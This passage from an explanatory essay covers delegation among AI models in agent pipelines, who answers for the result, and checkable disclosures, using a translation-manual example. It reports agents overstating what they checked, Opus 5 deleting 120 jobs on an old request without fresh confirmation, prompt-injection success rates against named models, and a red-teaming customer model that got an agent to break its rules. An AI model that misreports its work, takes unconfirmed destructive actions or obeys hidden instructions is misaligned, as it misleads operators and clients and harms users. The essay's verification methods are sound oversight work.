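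In an invented example, $p$ is 10%, and the strong model would find the flaw 90% of the time and the cheap model 60%. If the strong model reads every file, the remaining risk is 1.1%. If the cheap model reads three quarters of the files, $d$ falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675, and the remaining risk is 3.5%. The operator gets the same clean report in both cases, but the risk is about three times as high when the cheap model does most of the reading, which might justify a second review.

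The choice of model can also affect how easily an attacker can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in a file it reads. In tests reported in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, an attacker given up to 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the cheaper Luna. An operator who chose Sol to read untrusted code would want to know if Luna was reading it instead. But price isn't a reliable guide here either. In a separate coding test, hidden instructions worked slightly less often on Sonnet 5 (0.31% of attempts) than on the more expensive Opus 5 (0.56%).

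The two views are compatible, since a seller can list the helpers and still answer for the whole result. A list matters most when the buyer can't judge the result and an error would do serious damage. The list can be false, and an operator who reads "Opus did everything" may check less than they should, but these are reasons to make the list verifiable rather than omit it.

### Who answers for what

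Up to four parties can be involved in producing one answer: the operator, the company that sells the agent, the gateway and the model provider. Sometimes one company has two of these roles. For example, when a customer runs Claude Code through an Anthropic account, Anthropic supplies both the agent and the model, and there is no gateway.

A fair starting point is to hold each party responsible for the choices it controls. The operator controls the instructions, the settings and the decision to rely on the result. The agent's vendor controls the harness, including its default models, the advice it gives the lead model and the notices it shows. The gateway controls where each request goes. The provider controls which model answers and, as far as training allows, how truthfully its models report their work.

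The lead model isn't a fifth party that can answer for the result, because it can't refund money, pay for damage or lose a customer. When it writes that it has personally checked every finding, that assurance is only as reliable as the evidence or the company behind it.

Suppose a translation agency runs the agent, delivers the pump manual to a client, and later learns of the 50-minute error. The agency is the operator here. Its records can help to show who chose the model that made the mistake:

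| What the agency finds | Who made the choice |
|---|---|
| Its own settings or instructions asked for Haiku | The agency |
| It asked for Opus, but the lead model named Haiku in the call | The agent's vendor, if its harness let the call override the agency's setting |
| The request named one model and the response names another | The provider or the gateway, depending on which one redirected the request |
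| Request and response both name Opus, but the text fails a well-controlled test of model identity | Probably the gateway |
| Opus translated the segment | Nobody downgraded it, and the strong model made the error |

The second case is the most debatable. The vendor could reply that its documentation explains the override and that the agency could have turned Haiku off. That reply fails if the documentation didn't yet mention the override, and Cursor's didn't in July 2026.

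In all five cases the client can reasonably go to the agency first, because it bought a manual from the agency and may never have heard of the gateway. Whether the agency can then recover its costs from another company depends on its contracts and the applicable law. Whatever the contract terms, the agency will have trouble making its case without records.

Authorisation doesn't settle responsibility to the client. An agency that told its agent to use Haiku for routine text authorised the downgrade, perhaps sensibly, but the client had no part in that decision. If the agency had promised the client a translation by Opus, the client received a downgrade it hadn't authorised, even though the agent followed its instructions exactly.

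### A disclosure the operator can check

A useful disclosure can be short. For the 4,000-segment manual, it needs four items:

| Item | Example | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model for each subtask | Haiku translated segments 1–1,200, and Opus translated the rest | Compare the list with the call records, and the workers' files with the finished rows |
| The checks, and the model that made them | Opus compared 400 of Haiku's segments with the source | Look for those segments in the record of what Opus read, then test the check with planted errors |
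| The parts nobody checked | Haiku's other 800 segments and all of Opus's own | Subtract the verified checks from the full list of segments |
| The subtasks the agent may never delegate | The 200 safety warnings | Search every brief and every worker's output for the warnings |

The harness should fill in as much of this as possible from its records. In OverclaimBench, agents seldom admitted what they had left out, which is a good reason not to leave this to the lead model, especially for the third item. The lead model can add explanations, such as why it chose those 400 segments.

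Smyth and colleagues' method for detecting untouched files also works for the second item. A script can take each segment's source and translation, discard any text that appears elsewhere in the file, and search for the rest in the tool results that Opus received. If segment 317 never appears there, Opus didn't check it after Haiku translated it.

If the segment does appear, Opus had the chance to check it but could still have missed an error. In a follow-up to the proof review, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to approve the text. The reports that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because the model had reconstructed the familiar argument instead of examining the one it was given. A checking model could misread a translation in the same way, for instance by reading "50 minutes" as "15 minutes" because it had just seen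 15 in the source.

An operator can test whether a check works by planting errors. Before Opus reviews Haiku's segments, the operator can change a number or remove a "not" in 20 of them and keep a private list of the changes. If Opus catches 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The operator must restore the 20 segments afterwards. Smyth and colleagues took a further precaution worth copying by confirming that a model could find each planted defect from the relevant files alone, and that it reported nothing after they removed the defect. Without this step, a missed error might have been too obscure for any reviewer to find.

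For the last item, the operator has to turn the rule into something a program can test. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a flight-booking agent with 20 rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Each rule has its own checker, which reads the full record of the conversation and the tool calls, because a breach may leave no trace in the agent's final reply. Sixteen of the checkers are simple programs. The researchers then trained a small model to act as a customer and look for weaknesses. In 50 test conversations, the best version of this model got the agent to break 12 of the 20 rules at least once.

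Such a checker can easily test the rule "No subagent may receive or write segments 3,001 to 3,200", as long as the harness keeps complete briefs, tool results and output files. The briefs alone are not enough, because a subagent could open the whole manual and translate the warnings without the brief mentioning them. A rule like "Never delegate anything important" is too vague to check this way.

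Preventing a breach is better than finding one later, but an instruction in the prompt isn't enough to prevent one. In one test in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, the harness had included a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user. Opus 5 treated an earlier request to clean up as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. The translation job's operator can have the strong model translate the safety warnings in a separate session with subagents turned off, and keep the warnings out of the file that the other agents receive.

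A customer who doesn't run the harness can't do most of these checks alone. They can get the seller to agree in advance to keep the records, then pick 20 segments at random after delivery and ask for the brief, the call record and the worker's original output for each. The seller could still forge these, but the forged records would have to match one another, the finished file and any invoice the customer can see. A seller that can't produce any records has no basis for the list of models it supplied.
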